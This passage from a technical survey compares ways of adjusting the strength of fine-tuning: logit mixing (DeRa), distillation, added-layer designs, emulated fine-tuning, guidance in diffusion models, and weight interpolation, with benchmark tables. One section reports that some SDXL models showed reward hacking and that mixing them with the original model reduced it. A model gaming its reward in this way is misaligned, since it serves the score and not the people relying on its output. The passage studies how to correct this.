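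Liu and colleagues also used DeRa to decide on a single retraining run. Zephyr-7B is an open chat model trained by DPO at β = 0.1, and its developers also released the SFT checkpoint. They tested λ from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.2 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. The score was close to its peak at λ = 1 and only slightly lower at λ = 0.5, so a stronger penalty looked affordable. They then retrained the model at β = 0.2. It scored 7.23 on MT-Bench, against 7.37 for the original, and it kept much more of the SFT model's ability on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics:

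| Model | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 36.47 | 43.58 | 59.78 |
| Original, β = 0.1 | 12.74 | 57.45 | 59.23 |
| Retrained, β = 0.2 | 30.02 | 54.72 | 61.55 |

DPO had cut the original model's GSM8K score by almost two thirds. Doubling β recovered most of the loss while keeping most of the gain on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The scores in the table are for the retrained model, not a mixture. They support using DeRa to find a promising β, but they don't show that the mixture at λ = 0.5 would do as well at mathematics.

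### Where the β/λ rule breaks down in practice

*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested DeRa at λ = 2 on four other pairs of SFT and DPO models. On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges answers to difficult prompts, Qwen2.5-7B's win rate rose from 45.5% for the DPO model to 58.0% with DeRa, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 26.2% to 36.3%. Of the smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B improved from 11.6% to 19.8%, while Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 15.6% to 9.9%. On AlpacaEval 2, a similar benchmark, the reported scores of both small models were lower with DeRa than with DPO by about half or more, but the paper's table lists identical DeRa figures for the two, so at least one entry may be a copying error.

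The same paper also allows a comparison that its text does not discuss. For a different purpose, Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B by DPO at several settings, and two of these runs differ only in β. They used the β = 0.01 run as the DPO model for DeRa, and the β = 0.005 run is the retrained model that DeRa at λ = 2 should imitate.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
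| DPO, β = 0.01 | 25.20% | 45.50% |
| DPO, β = 0.005 | 26.94% | 46.70% |
| DeRa, λ = 2 | 36.53% | 58.00% |

Halving β in training hardly changed the scores, while doubling λ raised them by more than 11 points. This is probably because one pass over the preference data at a low learning rate does not bring the model near the optimum for either β. The learning rate and the length of training then determine how far the model moves, and β matters less. At a learning rate ten times higher, halving β cut the Arena-Hard score from 31.0% to 9.7%. DeRa does not depend on reaching the optimum, because it doubles whatever difference training produced. The mixture was the better model here, but it was a very poor predictor of the effect of retraining.

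### Incoherence at high λ

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues used DeRa on a model that rewrites a list of arguments for and against a proposal as ordinary prose, without adding content. They trained a reward model on human labels for whether a rewrite contained invented material, then trained PaLM 2 against it at β = 0.1, using only 60 prompts. They varied λ from 0.011 to 10.

In one example, about cancelling student debt, the response at λ = 0.011 included a claim about low-income borrowers that was not in the list of arguments. At λ = 2 it kept to the arguments and read naturally. At λ = 5 it copied the arguments verbatim, with stray characters between them. The test was qualitative and included no retrained models, so it cannot show whether a lower β would have had the same effect.

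The copying and the stray characters probably have different causes. A verbatim copy adds nothing, so it satisfies the reward perfectly, and a model retrained with a very weak penalty might well copy too. Stray characters earn no reward, so they are more likely to come from errors in the probabilities of rare tokens, which extrapolation magnifies. If the reference gives an irrelevant token a probability of one in a million and the aligned model gives it one in 100,000, its unnormalised weight is 0.1 at λ = 5 and 10,000 at λ = 10, compared with about 1 for a token to which both models give a probability close to 1. Sampling only from the most probable tokens, a common practice, does not help if it is done after mixing, because the bad token is by then among the most probable. A user could instead exclude tokens with a very low probability under the aligned model before mixing the two models.

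### Training one model to imitate the mixture

A user who has found a good λ can avoid running two models by training a single student model to reproduce the mixture's next-token distribution. This distillation takes less compute than retraining at β/λ. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Adding Alignment Control to Language Models*, started from the aligned model and found that the student's Arena-Hard score varied with λ. Zhu and colleagues started from the reference model and called the method training-time realignment, or TrRa. In both cases, the loss is the KL divergence from the student's next-token distribution to DeRa's.

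Zhu and colleagues tested TrRa on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. As the aligned model they used DeepScaleR, which other developers had trained from that model with 3,800 GPU-hours of RL on mathematics problems. DeepScaleR is more accurate and more concise than the original. The student trained for only 200 steps on batches of 16 solutions. The table gives accuracy on three mathematics tests, in per cent, and the average reduction in response length relative to the reference model.

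| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | Fewer tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 30.00 | 19.58 | 80.23 | |
| Aligned (DeepScaleR) | 37.50 | 30.41 | 85.20 | 33.86% |
| TrRa, λ = 0.5 | 38.33 | 28.75 | 83.70 | 17.42% |
| TrRa, λ = 1.5 | 41.25 | 30.83 | 85.20 | 37.48% |
| TrRa, λ = 2 | 37.50 | 28.33 | 84.98 | 42.11% |
| TrRa, λ = 5 | 31.25 | 27.50 | 83.95 | 47.83% |
| TrRa, λ = 10 | 29.58 | 25.00 | 81.58 | 50.83% |
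| TrRa, λ = 2, repeated once | 29.17 | 25.00 | 81.35 | 54.63% |
| TrRa, λ = 2, repeated twice | 14.58 | 15.42 | 75.93 | 60.48% |

Zhu and colleagues emphasise the 54.63% reduction, which they say came without any loss of performance. That is roughly true relative to the reference model, but compared with the aligned model, accuracy fell by 8 points on AIME 2024, 5 on AIME 2025 and 4 on MATH-500. The model at λ = 1.5 looks like a better compromise, since it was slightly more concise than DeepScaleR and at least as accurate, although its lead on AIME 2024 is only 9 more correct answers in 240 attempts.

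The repeated runs used the student from the previous round as the new aligned model. One repetition at λ = 2 shortened responses more than a single run at λ = 5 or even λ = 10. If every student matched its target exactly, that repetition would be the same as a single run at λ = 4, because doubling a log ratio twice quadruples it. The students evidently do not match their targets exactly, so the λ of a distilled model is only nominal, and a user has to measure its actual effect.

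### Distillation on the student's own text

TrRa trains its student on a fixed set of solutions. In on-policy distillation, the student instead learns from text that it generates itself, while a teacher model supplies the target probability for each token. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, show that this is a form of RL with a KL penalty. For any reference model,

KL(π ‖ π_teacher) = KL(π ‖ π_ref) − E[ log(π_teacher/π_ref) ]

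Minimising the left-hand side is therefore the same as maximising a reward of log(π_teacher/π_ref) with β = 1. Multiplying that reward by λ makes the optimum the geometric mixture at λ, with the teacher as the aligned model. Yang and colleagues call this ExOPD when λ is above 1.

In theory this removes DeRa's approximation, since the optimum is the mixture over whole responses. In practice, Yang and colleagues give each token credit only for its own reward and ignore its effect on later tokens. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026), which uses ExOPD as a baseline, writes the resulting training signal for a token as

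λ · log(p_teacher/p_ref) − log(p/p_ref)

where p is the student's current probability for the token. On average, this signal stops changing the student once its next-token distribution equals DeRa's. So ExOPD, in its usual implementation, has the same target as DeRa and TrRa, including the error in the first token of the three-response example. Crediting each token with later rewards as well would correct the target, though it would make the training signal noisier.

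Yang and colleagues used GRPO to train separate teachers for mathematics and programming from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, then distilled each back into the original model at values of λ from 0 to 1.5. Accuracy and response length rose steadily between λ = 0 and λ = 1. At λ = 1.25, the student averaged 48.0% on four mathematics tests, compared with 46.0% for the teacher and 46.5% for ordinary distillation. On three programming tests it averaged 62.1%, compared with 61.2% for the teacher. Another 100 steps of RL raised the mathematics teacher's average to only 46.9%, so extra training alone does not explain the student's advantage. A single student trained on both teachers also outperformed each of them in its own subject, averaging 47.7% in mathematics and 62.0% in programming.

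At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and performance could fall. Yang and colleagues suggest that the student then exploits the implicit reward by favouring tokens with extreme log ratios, the same weakness that can make DeRa incoherent. According to *REOPD* (2026), using a single λ for every token amplifies these extremes and means developers must choose λ again for each training setting. *REOPD* proposes adjusting the amount of extrapolation to the signal's reliability.

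Responses also became longer as λ rose, whereas in the TrRa experiment they became shorter. This is because the Qwen3 teachers wrote longer answers than their reference model, while DeepScaleR wrote shorter answers than its own. Extrapolation exaggerates any change in length caused by fine-tuning, even if the reward did not target length.

### One model with two paths

Distillation fixes λ again. To keep it adjustable without storing two complete models, Zhu, Zhang and Wang add a single layer to the model, a design Zhu and colleagues later developed as inference-time realignment (InRa). They copy the bottom layer, insert the copy below the original layers, and set its output weights to zero. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to its input, so the new layer at first passes its input through unchanged. They then train only this layer, for example by DPO.

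During generation, the input follows two paths. One goes through the new layer and then the rest of the model to produce the aligned logits. The other skips the new layer and produces the reference logits. The final step mixes the two sets of logits with weight λ, as in DeRa. For Qwen2.5-7B, the new layer adds 222 million parameters, compared with more than 7 billion for a second full model, and training it took 50 minutes instead of 3 hours 35 minutes. But the cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens doubles in size, and the design saves little computation during generation because the upper layers still have to process both paths. Merging the paths in an early layer would save more, but Zhu and colleagues found that it often made the model repeat meaningless characters.

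At λ = 1, the Qwen2.5-7B model with the added layer scored 45.1% on Arena-Hard, close to the 45.5% for full DPO. It scored 30.5% at λ = 0.5 and 50.3% at λ = 2, below DeRa's 58.0%. But performance in multi-turn conversation fell, with the second-turn MT-Bench score dropping from 7.01 in the SFT model to 6.70 at λ = 1 and 5.58 at λ = 2. Zhu and colleagues blame the preference data, which contained only single-turn conversations. That cannot be the whole explanation, because full DPO on the same data raised the second-turn score to 7.80, and DeRa at λ = 2 raised it to 8.28. A model that can change only one layer may be more prone to this damage. Further supervised training on multi-turn conversations reduced the problem. Changing λ during the conversation also helped. The second-turn score was 7.71 with λ = 2 for the first turn and 0.3 for the second.

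Zhu and colleagues also used the design to control how long a model reasons. They trained the added layer on short solutions without the preceding reasoning, so that λ = 0 gives the original slow reasoner and λ = 1 gives quick answers. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME 2024, the change was far from gradual:

| λ | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 55.00% | 11,224 |
| 0 | 51.67% | 10,576 |
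| 0.25 | 47.50% | 9,942 |
| 0.5 | 42.92% | 8,718 |
| 0.75 | 11.25% | 712 |
| 1 | 11.25% | 619 |

Between λ = 0.5 and 0.75, responses became about a twelfth as long and accuracy fell sharply. A few tokens, such as the one that ends the reasoning, probably determine response length, and a small change in their logits can switch the model from long responses to short ones. The model's behaviour can therefore change abruptly even when λ changes every next-token distribution smoothly.

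The row for λ = −0.25 uses a negative weight, which the β/λ rule does not normally cover. A negative λ moves the mixture past the reference model, away from the aligned model, and corresponds to training on the reward with its sign reversed. Here, the reversed reward penalises answering quickly. Average accuracy over the three mathematics tests rose by about 4 points.

### Borrowing the difference from a smaller pair

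All these methods need an aligned model of the size that the user wants to run, or the means to train one. Emulated fine-tuning, which Mitchell and colleagues introduced, removes that requirement by taking the effect of fine-tuning from a smaller pair of models. For each token, it computes

large reference logit + λ · (small aligned logit − small reference logit)

The result replaces the usual sum in step 3 of DeRa. If the large model gives two tokens logits of 3 and 1, and fine-tuning changed the small model's logits for them by −1 and +1, the new logits at λ = 1 are both 2. The first token's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.5. The user has to run three models, but two are small. All three must share a vocabulary. According to Liu and colleagues, Mitchell and colleagues used the method mainly to study which abilities come from a model's size and which from fine-tuning. A separate group then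 named it proxy-tuning and showed that it can compete with ordinary fine-tuning on a range of benchmarks.

In terms of the β/λ rule, the formula applies the small pair's implicit reward to the large reference model. In DeRa, λ = 1 reproduces an aligned model that someone has already trained and tested, and the token-by-token approximation is exact there. No such model exists when the logit difference comes from a small pair, and the approximation is generally inexact at every λ except 0. The small pair's log ratios may also be unreliable for text that only the large model would write.

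Distillation can also build a difference borrowed from other models into a student's weights. When Yang and colleagues distilled a 30-billion-parameter teacher into a 4-billion-parameter student, they first used the student's initial version as the reference, so the log ratio reflected both fine-tuning and the difference in size. Even so, extrapolating at λ = 1.25 raised the average mathematics score from 42.6% to 45.3%. Using the teacher's pre-RL version as the reference instead improved results further in a test with a smaller teacher and student. *$D^2$-OPD* (2026) describes a related method, Direct-OPD, which takes its reward from the teacher's log ratio but applies the KL penalty relative to the student's own starting point. Direct-OPD's target has the same form as emulated fine-tuning, with the student in place of the large reference model, and only the student has to run after training.

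## Mixing denoising outputs in diffusion and flow models

Image generators produce no next-token logits, but they do produce an output at every denoising step, and a user can mix these outputs with the same weights. Jin and colleagues call this Reinforcement Learning Guidance (RLG). With a flow model, it works as follows:

1. Load the reference model and the aligned model, choose λ, and draw a sample of pure noise.
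2. Give both models the same noisy image, time and prompt. Each returns a velocity.
3. Add λ times the aligned velocity to (1 − λ) times the reference velocity.
4. Move the image one step along the mixed velocity, then go back to step 2 until no noise remains.

If the reference velocity for a pixel is 0.5 and the aligned velocity is 0.7, λ = 2 gives 0.9 and λ = 0.5 gives 0.6. At every step, both models take the mixture's current noisy image as input, just as both models in DeRa take the text the mixture has generated so far. Jin and colleagues used 20 steps in all their image experiments.

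Mixing velocities is exactly equivalent to mixing scores with the same weights. On the straight path between data and noise, the score at x_t is −(x_t + (1 − t)v)/t, where v is the velocity. The x_t term is the same for both models and the weights sum to 1, so mixing leaves that term unchanged. A diffusion model's noise estimates are proportional to its scores, so step 3 works for them too.

Most image generators use classifier-free guidance, which runs the model with and without the prompt, so mixing two models requires four network evaluations per step. Jin and colleagues kept the guidance strength at each generator's usual value and changed only λ.

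### DeRaDiff and Gaussian steps

Many diffusion samplers treat each step as a draw from a Gaussian distribution over slightly less noisy images. *DeRaDiff* forms the geometric mixture of the two models' Gaussians at every step, as DeRa does with next-token distributions. The mixture is also Gaussian when its variance is positive:

σ²_mix = 1 / [ (1 − λ)/σ²_ref + λ/σ²_aligned ]

μ_mix = σ²_mix · [ (1 − λ) · μ_ref/σ²_ref + λ · μ_aligned/σ²_aligned ]

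For λ between 0 and 1, the mean leans towards the model with the smaller variance. If the reference has mean 0 and variance 1 and the aligned model has mean 1 and variance 0.5, λ = 0.5 gives a mean of 0.67 and a variance of 0.67.

In practice, the noise schedule gives both models the same variance, so mixing changes only the mean. A step's mean is a linear function of the noise estimate, so mixing the means is the same as mixing the noise estimates. DeRaDiff and RLG therefore use the same mixture and differ only in the sampler. RLG's solver is deterministic after the initial draw, while the sampler in the DeRaDiff experiments adds fresh noise at every step. *Diffusion Blend* (Cheng, Doudi et al., 2025) arrives at the same mixture for continuous-time diffusion.

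### Is mixing equivalent to retraining?

Jin and colleagues describe changing λ as "mathematically equivalent" to changing the KL coefficient. They point out that the mixed score is the gradient of the log of p_ref^(1−λ) · p_aligned^λ, where both densities are for noisy images. As the noise disappears, this product becomes the geometric mixture that retraining at β/λ would give. The argument is correct for the last moment of denoising, but to finish with the right distribution, a sampler needs the score of the noised target distribution at every noise level. The mixed score doesn't provide this, because mixing two noised distributions does not give the same result as adding noise to their mixture.

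An example with single numbers instead of images shows the difference. Suppose the reference model draws numbers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the aligned model draws from one with mean 0 and variance 0.5. The aligned model is the exact optimum for a reward of −βx²/2, which penalises distance from zero. Retraining on the same reward at β/2 would give a variance of 1/3.

Adding noise with a variance of 1 gives the target a variance of 4/3, so its score is −0.75x. The noised reference has a score of −0.5x and the noised aligned model has a score of −0.667x, so at λ = 2 the mixed score is −0.833x. The mixed score pulls samples towards zero too strongly, as it does at every noise level above zero.

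These excess pulls accumulate. Going from noise variance s to no noise, a deterministic sampler for a model with variance v shrinks the sample's variance by a factor of v/(v + s). Mixing the scores multiplies the two models' factors, raised to the powers 1 − λ and λ. If s is very large at the start, the final variance is

(σ²_ref)^(1−λ) · (σ²_aligned)^λ

For λ = 2 this is 0.25 instead of 1/3. A stochastic sampler that takes many small steps gets closer, at 0.292, because the fresh noise partly corrects earlier errors.

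| λ | Variance of exact mixture | Deterministic sampler | Stochastic sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.707 | 0.693 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.292 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.125 | 0.194 |

The exact mixture has a variance of 0.25 at λ = 3, so the deterministic sampler at λ = 2 behaves as if λ were 3. At λ = 0.5 it behaves as if λ were 0.41. The effective λ therefore changes faster than the nominal λ. In the earlier case where the aligned variance is twice the reference variance, no exact mixture exists at λ = 2, but the deterministic sampler would return samples with a variance of 4.

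The error has the same cause as DeRa's. When λ is above 1, step-by-step mixing gives too little probability to intermediate states that lead to disagreement between the models. Here, those states are the noisy samples far from zero, so the output distribution is too narrow.

### What retraining would change at each step

Cheng and colleagues derive the term that separates a perfectly retrained model from the reference. At a noisy image x_t, the two scores differ by

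∇ log E[ exp( r(x₀)/β ) | x_t ]

where the average is over the clean images x₀ that the reference model could produce from x_t. Retraining at β/λ would put λr/β in the exponent, whereas mixing multiplies the whole term by λ.

Suppose β = 1. One noisy image leads to rewards of 0 and 1 with equal probability, and another always leads to a reward of 0.62. The log of the average exponentiated reward is 0.62 for both, so the aligned model favors neither. The mixture doubles this value to 1.24 for both. Retraining at half the β instead puts 2r in the exponent, which gives 1.43 for the first image and 1.24 for the second, so only the retrained model would steer towards the first.

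Cheng and colleagues justify the mixture by replacing the log of the average exponential with the average of r/β, which does scale with λ. The replacement is accurate when the noisy image already determines most of the reward, as it does late in denoising. They warn that the method might fail if the user chooses a large λ, which lowers the KL coefficient greatly.

Jin and colleagues' one-dimensional check was a favourable case because the reward was linear. For a single Gaussian, a linear reward shifts the mean without changing the variance, so the mixed score is exact at every noise level. Their reference distribution had two clusters, so the mixed score was not exact, but the reward still left the width of each cluster unchanged. A quadratic reward like the one above would have been a harder test.

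Jin and colleagues acknowledge in their closing discussion that sampling with mixed scores does not guarantee the corresponding distribution, a problem RLG inherits from classifier-free guidance. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, show that guidance does not generate the geometric mixture of the labelled and unlabelled distributions with either standard sampler, the stochastic DDPM or the deterministic DDIM. They also find that guidance affects the two samplers differently, as in the table above.

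### Correcting the sampler

Jin and colleagues also cite *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion* (2025), which deals with corrections for annealing, guidance and products of models. For a mixture of two models, one can derive a correction by comparing how the product of the noised densities changes with the noise level and how a real diffusion would change. The difference is a weight for each sample. The user runs many samples in parallel with a stochastic sampler and, for each unit of noise variance removed, adds

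½ · λ(λ − 1) · ‖ score_aligned − score_ref ‖²

to the log of the sample's weight. (This form assumes that a noisy image is the clean image plus noise, without rescaling.) Resampling in proportion to the weights then works as in sequential Monte Carlo for text.

In the Gaussian example with λ = 2 and a noise variance of 1, a sample at x = 2 gains log weight at a rate of 0.11, while a sample at x = 0 gains none. With enough samples and small enough steps, the weights restore the variance of 1/3.

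The correction has the same drawbacks as for text, and uneven weights may be a greater problem because the squared difference is summed over all the image's dimensions. Neither RLG nor DeRaDiff includes such a correction, so whether the uncorrected mixture is close enough has to be tested by experiment.

### DeRaDiff against retrained models

*DeRaDiff* provides the most detailed comparison with retraining. It trained Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) with a version of DPO for diffusion models, at β = 500, 1,000, 2,000, 5,000, 8,000 and 10,000. (The scale of β depends on the training method, so these values aren't comparable with the 0.1 common for language models.) It then used each trained model as the aligned model in mixtures that imitated the other five, and scored images for 500 prompts with three automatic measures: PickScore and HPS v2, which predict human preferences, and CLIP, which measures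 how well an image matches its prompt.

For λ between 0 and 1, the average errors were below 0.5% of the average score on every measure. These errors are less impressive than they sound because the retrained models hardly differed from one another. The average PickScore only went from 0.2313 at β = 2,000 to 0.2308 at β = 10,000. The method therefore needs to be compared with the simplest prediction, that a retrained model will score the same as the aligned model one already has. The table shows this comparison for the model trained at β = 2,000.

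| Target β | λ | Retrained model | Mixture | Error of mixture | Error of guessing 0.2313 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 0.2273 | 0.2243 | 0.0030 | 0.0040 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.2314 | 0.2296 | 0.0018 | 0.0001 |
| 5,000 | 0.4 | 0.2311 | 0.2312 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
| 8,000 | 0.25 | 0.2312 | 0.2309 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 0.2308 | 0.2305 | 0.0003 | 0.0005 |

For interpolation, the two predictions are about equally good. At λ = 2 the guess is far better. At λ = 4 the mixture correctly predicts a drop in quality but exaggerates it.

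The six models form 15 pairs, and each pair gives one interpolation and one extrapolation. The average error of the naive guess follows from the six models' scores and is the same in both directions:

| Measure | Naive guess | DeRaDiff, λ below 1 | DeRaDiff, λ above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 0.0015 | 0.0004 | 0.0049 |
| HPS v2 | 0.0021 | 0.0008 | 0.0040 |
| CLIP | 0.0046 | 0.0016 | 0.0050 |

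Over all pairs, interpolation reduces the naive error by a factor of about three or four. Most of this reduction comes from the model trained at β = 500, the only one that scored clearly differently from the rest. Among the other five, the naive PickScore error averages 0.0003, so no method could improve on it much. These results therefore support interpolation as a way to recover from a β that was much too low, but they can't show whether it distinguishes between several reasonable values. Extrapolation was worse than the naive guess on all three measures.

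*DeRaDiff* cautions that a mixture and the retrained model may produce different-looking images even when their average scores are close.

### Undoing reward hacking

A separate experiment measured the recovery more directly. It used SDXL models trained at β = 250, 500 and 750, whose images showed drastic changes in contrast and colour, a sign of reward hacking. It mixed these models with the original SDXL to approximate a model trained at β = 2,000 that did not show reward hacking. It then compared the mixtures' images with that model's images using the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures the difference between the statistics of features that an image-recognition network extracts from two sets of images. A lower FID means the sets are more alike.

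| β of aligned model | λ | FID before mixing | FID after mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0.125 | 72.98 | 50.71 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 61.61 | 47.13 |
| 750 | 0.375 | 50.04 | 48.43 |

Mixing brought the two badly affected models much closer to the healthy one and had almost no effect on the third. But the results don't include the original SDXL's FID, even though that model gets seven eighths of the weight at λ = 0.125. If the healthy model had not moved far from the original, discarding the fine-tuning might have worked about as well. The results also omit the FID between two sets of images from the healthy model, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 47 to 51 points comes from random variation between sets.

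The saving in computation is less doubtful. Training SDXL once took about 336 GPU-hours, or a week on the experiments' two GPUs, so testing six values of β by retraining would take about 2,000 GPU-hours. If the user trains once, finds a promising λ and then retrains at the corresponding β, the total is about 672 GPU-hours. Using the mixture to generate images avoids the second training run but takes more computation for every image.

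### Why DeRaDiff fails above λ = 1

*DeRaDiff* attributes the weaker results above λ = 1 to the mixed variance, which can become negative or badly behaved when one of the weights is negative. That can happen only if the two models' variances differ. *DeRaDiff* sets them equal, so this explanation can't account for failures in that setting.

Above λ = 1, nearly all of the PickScore error comes from mixtures scoring lower than the retrained models. The mixture that should have imitated β = 1,000 scored 0.2296, between the real models at β = 1,000 and β = 500, as if the effective penalty were lower than its nominal value. Step-by-step mixing would produce this overshoot if images behaved like the Gaussian example. Extrapolation also magnifies errors in the networks' noise estimates, which would lower quality too, and the average scores are not enough to tell the two causes apart.

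### Diffusion Blend against retrained models

Cheng and colleagues found that extrapolation matched retraining more closely. They used RL to fine-tune Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 25 prompts about coloured objects, with a KL coefficient of 0.1 and rewards from ImageReward, a model that scores how well an image fits its prompt. On 1,000 new, similar prompts, the average reward of the mixtures closely followed that of retrained models, and at λ = 2 the images looked similar too. They chose a small training set so that RL would come close to the optimum, as the theory requires, which may partly explain the better match.

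Models trained for different rewards can also be mixed. In one experiment, equally mixing the outputs of a model trained on ImageReward and a model trained on a measure of aesthetic quality gave an average of 0.24 over the two rewards. A model trained on both rewards at once also averaged 0.24, while the original model averaged −0.18. Averaging the two models' weights instead of their outputs gave −0.08.

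Running both models took 11.1 seconds per image, compared with 5.5 for one. Cheng and colleagues avoided most of the extra time by choosing one of the models at random at each step, with probabilities equal to the weights. This took 5.6 seconds and gave nearly the same rewards as mixing. They prove that in continuous time the two methods give the same distribution, because the random choices average out. They did not use random selection to control the KL coefficient, since one of the weights may then be negative. When λ is between 0 and 1, however, both weights are positive, so the proof also covers a sampler that runs the aligned model with probability λ and the reference model otherwise. Such a sampler could weaken the effect of fine-tuning and take almost no longer than running one model.

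### What RLG gains by extrapolating

Jin and colleagues wanted to improve images rather than imitate retrained models, and they did no retraining apart from the one-dimensional check. They took public pairs of models and increased λ. On GenEval, the test of composition, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium scored 64.44% before fine-tuning and 93.20% after it. RLG raised this to 94.35% at λ = 1.4 and 94.25% at λ = 1.6. The gain is small, and the results have no margins of error.

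A second task was to generate an image containing a given text. Text-recognition software measured the text's accuracy, and a separate model scored the image's visual appeal.

| λ | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.543 | 5.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.785 | 5.28 |
| 1 | 0.886 | 5.20 |
| 1.6 | 0.910 | 5.13 |
| 2.8 | 0.930 | 5.00 |

Raising λ from 1 to 2.8 lowered the aesthetic score by 0.20, as much as the original fine-tuning did, but improved accuracy only about an eighth as much. This contradicts Jin and colleagues' claim that the higher accuracy came without much effect on the aesthetic score. A user who needs legible text may still accept the drop.

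A third model had been trained with GRPO to maximise PickScore, so the other measures can show whether a higher PickScore reflects better images. The β/λ rule does not hold exactly for GRPO. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which the mixture scored higher than the reference model on ImageReward.

| λ | PickScore | ImageReward | Wins against reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.75 | 0.99 | |
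| 1 | 23.29 | 1.40 | 82.7% |
| 1.4 | 23.48 | 1.40 | 82.7% |
| 1.8 | 23.56 | 1.41 | 80.8% |
| 2.4 | 23.58 | 1.39 | 77.5% |

PickScore kept rising, but average ImageReward stayed flat and the win rate fell by 5 points, so some images improved while more became worse than the reference model's. The aesthetic score rose throughout, from 6.45 at λ = 1 to 6.66 at λ = 2.4, so whether the strongest setting is an improvement depends on the measure.

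Extrapolation worked more evenly for Stable Diffusion 1.5 fine-tuned with DPO. The fine-tuning had changed the model only a little, raising ImageReward from −0.02 to 0.20. Extrapolating to λ = 2.4 raised ImageReward to 0.32 and also improved PickScore and the aesthetic score. For SDXL, fine-tuned with another preference method, extrapolating to λ = 1.4 improved ImageReward by only 0.02. Gains were also small for filling in missing parts of images, where the preference score rose from 0.358 to 0.368 at λ = 1.4, and for drawing a particular subject from reference photographs.

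The clearest departure from the theory came from two models trained to change the file size of compressed images. For the model that favours large files, the average size relative to the original model's images rose from 1.35 at λ = 1 to a peak of 1.43 at λ = 1.6, then fell to 1.37 at λ = 3. File size was the reward, and expected reward cannot fall as λ rises if the mixture is exact and the model is fully trained. At least one of these assumptions must therefore have failed by λ = 3, unless the drop is sampling noise from the 180 images per setting. For the model that favours small files, the ratio fell from 0.45 at λ = 1 to 0.18 at λ = 1.6, then barely changed.

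### Interpolate or extrapolate?

Jin and colleagues emphasise λ above 1, while *DeRaDiff* treats interpolation as the reliable range. The results conflict less than they appear to, because the two papers measured success differently. Jin and colleagues checked whether RLG raised the score, while *DeRaDiff* checked whether the score matched a retrained model's. A sampler that overshoots, so that λ = 2 acts like λ = 3, could pass the first test but would fail the second.

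The two studies also extrapolated by different amounts. Jin and colleagues went no higher than λ = 3 and got most of their best results with λ between 1.2 and 2.8. In the DeRaDiff comparisons, λ (the aligned model's β divided by the target β) reached 20, and more than half of the extrapolations used λ = 4 or higher.

The results also depended on the starting model. SDXL's PickScore was already close to its best at β = 2,000, and retraining at β = 500 lowered it, so even a perfect imitation of the retrained model would have produced worse images. But the DPO-trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 still had room to improve. Extrapolation is therefore more likely to help when the original fine-tuning was too weak.

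### A guarantee from robot control

Mixing can also improve the policy of a robot, meaning the distribution from which it chooses actions. Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, call their version CFGRL. They define the advantage A of an action as how much more future reward it brings, on average, than the reference policy's usual choice in the same situation. They then consider policies of the form

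π_λ(action) ∝ π_ref(action) · f(A)^λ

and prove that if f is never negative and never decreases as A increases, π_λ earns at least as much expected reward as π_ref for any λ ≥ 0. With f(A) = exp(A/β), this is the familiar KL-penalised optimum at β/λ.

The guarantee covers improvement only over the reference policy, so it does not ensure that λ = 3 will beat λ = 1. The proof also assumes exact advantages and exact sampling from π_λ, and Frans and colleagues acknowledge that both are idealised.

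CFGRL needs only one network. In the version that uses estimated advantages, each action in the training data gets a label of 1 if its advantage is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and training omits the label for a tenth of the examples. The network serves as the aligned model when the label is set to 1 and as the reference when it gets no label.

With these labels, f is 0 or 1, so raising it to any positive power changes nothing, and the ideal policy is the same for every λ above 0. Yet Frans and colleagues found that changing λ could still improve performance. Step-by-step mixing can explain this. A partly noised action could have come from either a good or a bad one, so its probability of carrying the label 1 lies between 0 and 1, and raising it to a different power gives a different value. Even with perfect networks, the results would therefore depend on λ and depart from the exact mixture,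 and in this case the departure was useful.

In another version, the label is a goal that the robot should reach, and λ = 1 is ordinary imitation of the actions that led to that goal. Frans and colleagues compared this with λ = 3 on 24 simulated tasks, and λ = 3 did better on most of them. The success rate rose from 4% to 30% in a giant maze and from 13% to 37% in moving a cube using camera images. On a few tasks λ = 3 did slightly worse, including a maze with teleporters, where success fell from 46% to 41%.

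## Interpolating weights to weaken fine-tuning

To avoid running two models at every step, a user can average their parameters into a single model:

1. Load both checkpoints. They must have the same architecture, so that every parameter in one has a counterpart in the other.
2. Choose λ between 0 and 1.
3. Replace each parameter with (1 − λ) times its reference value plus λ times its aligned value.
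4. Save the result and run it as an ordinary model.

If a parameter is 0.20 in the reference model and 0.26 in the aligned model, λ = 0.5 gives 0.23. Interpolating the weights is plain arithmetic and needs neither data nor a GPU. But each value of λ needs its own set of weights, so switching λ between prompts is less convenient than with logit mixing.

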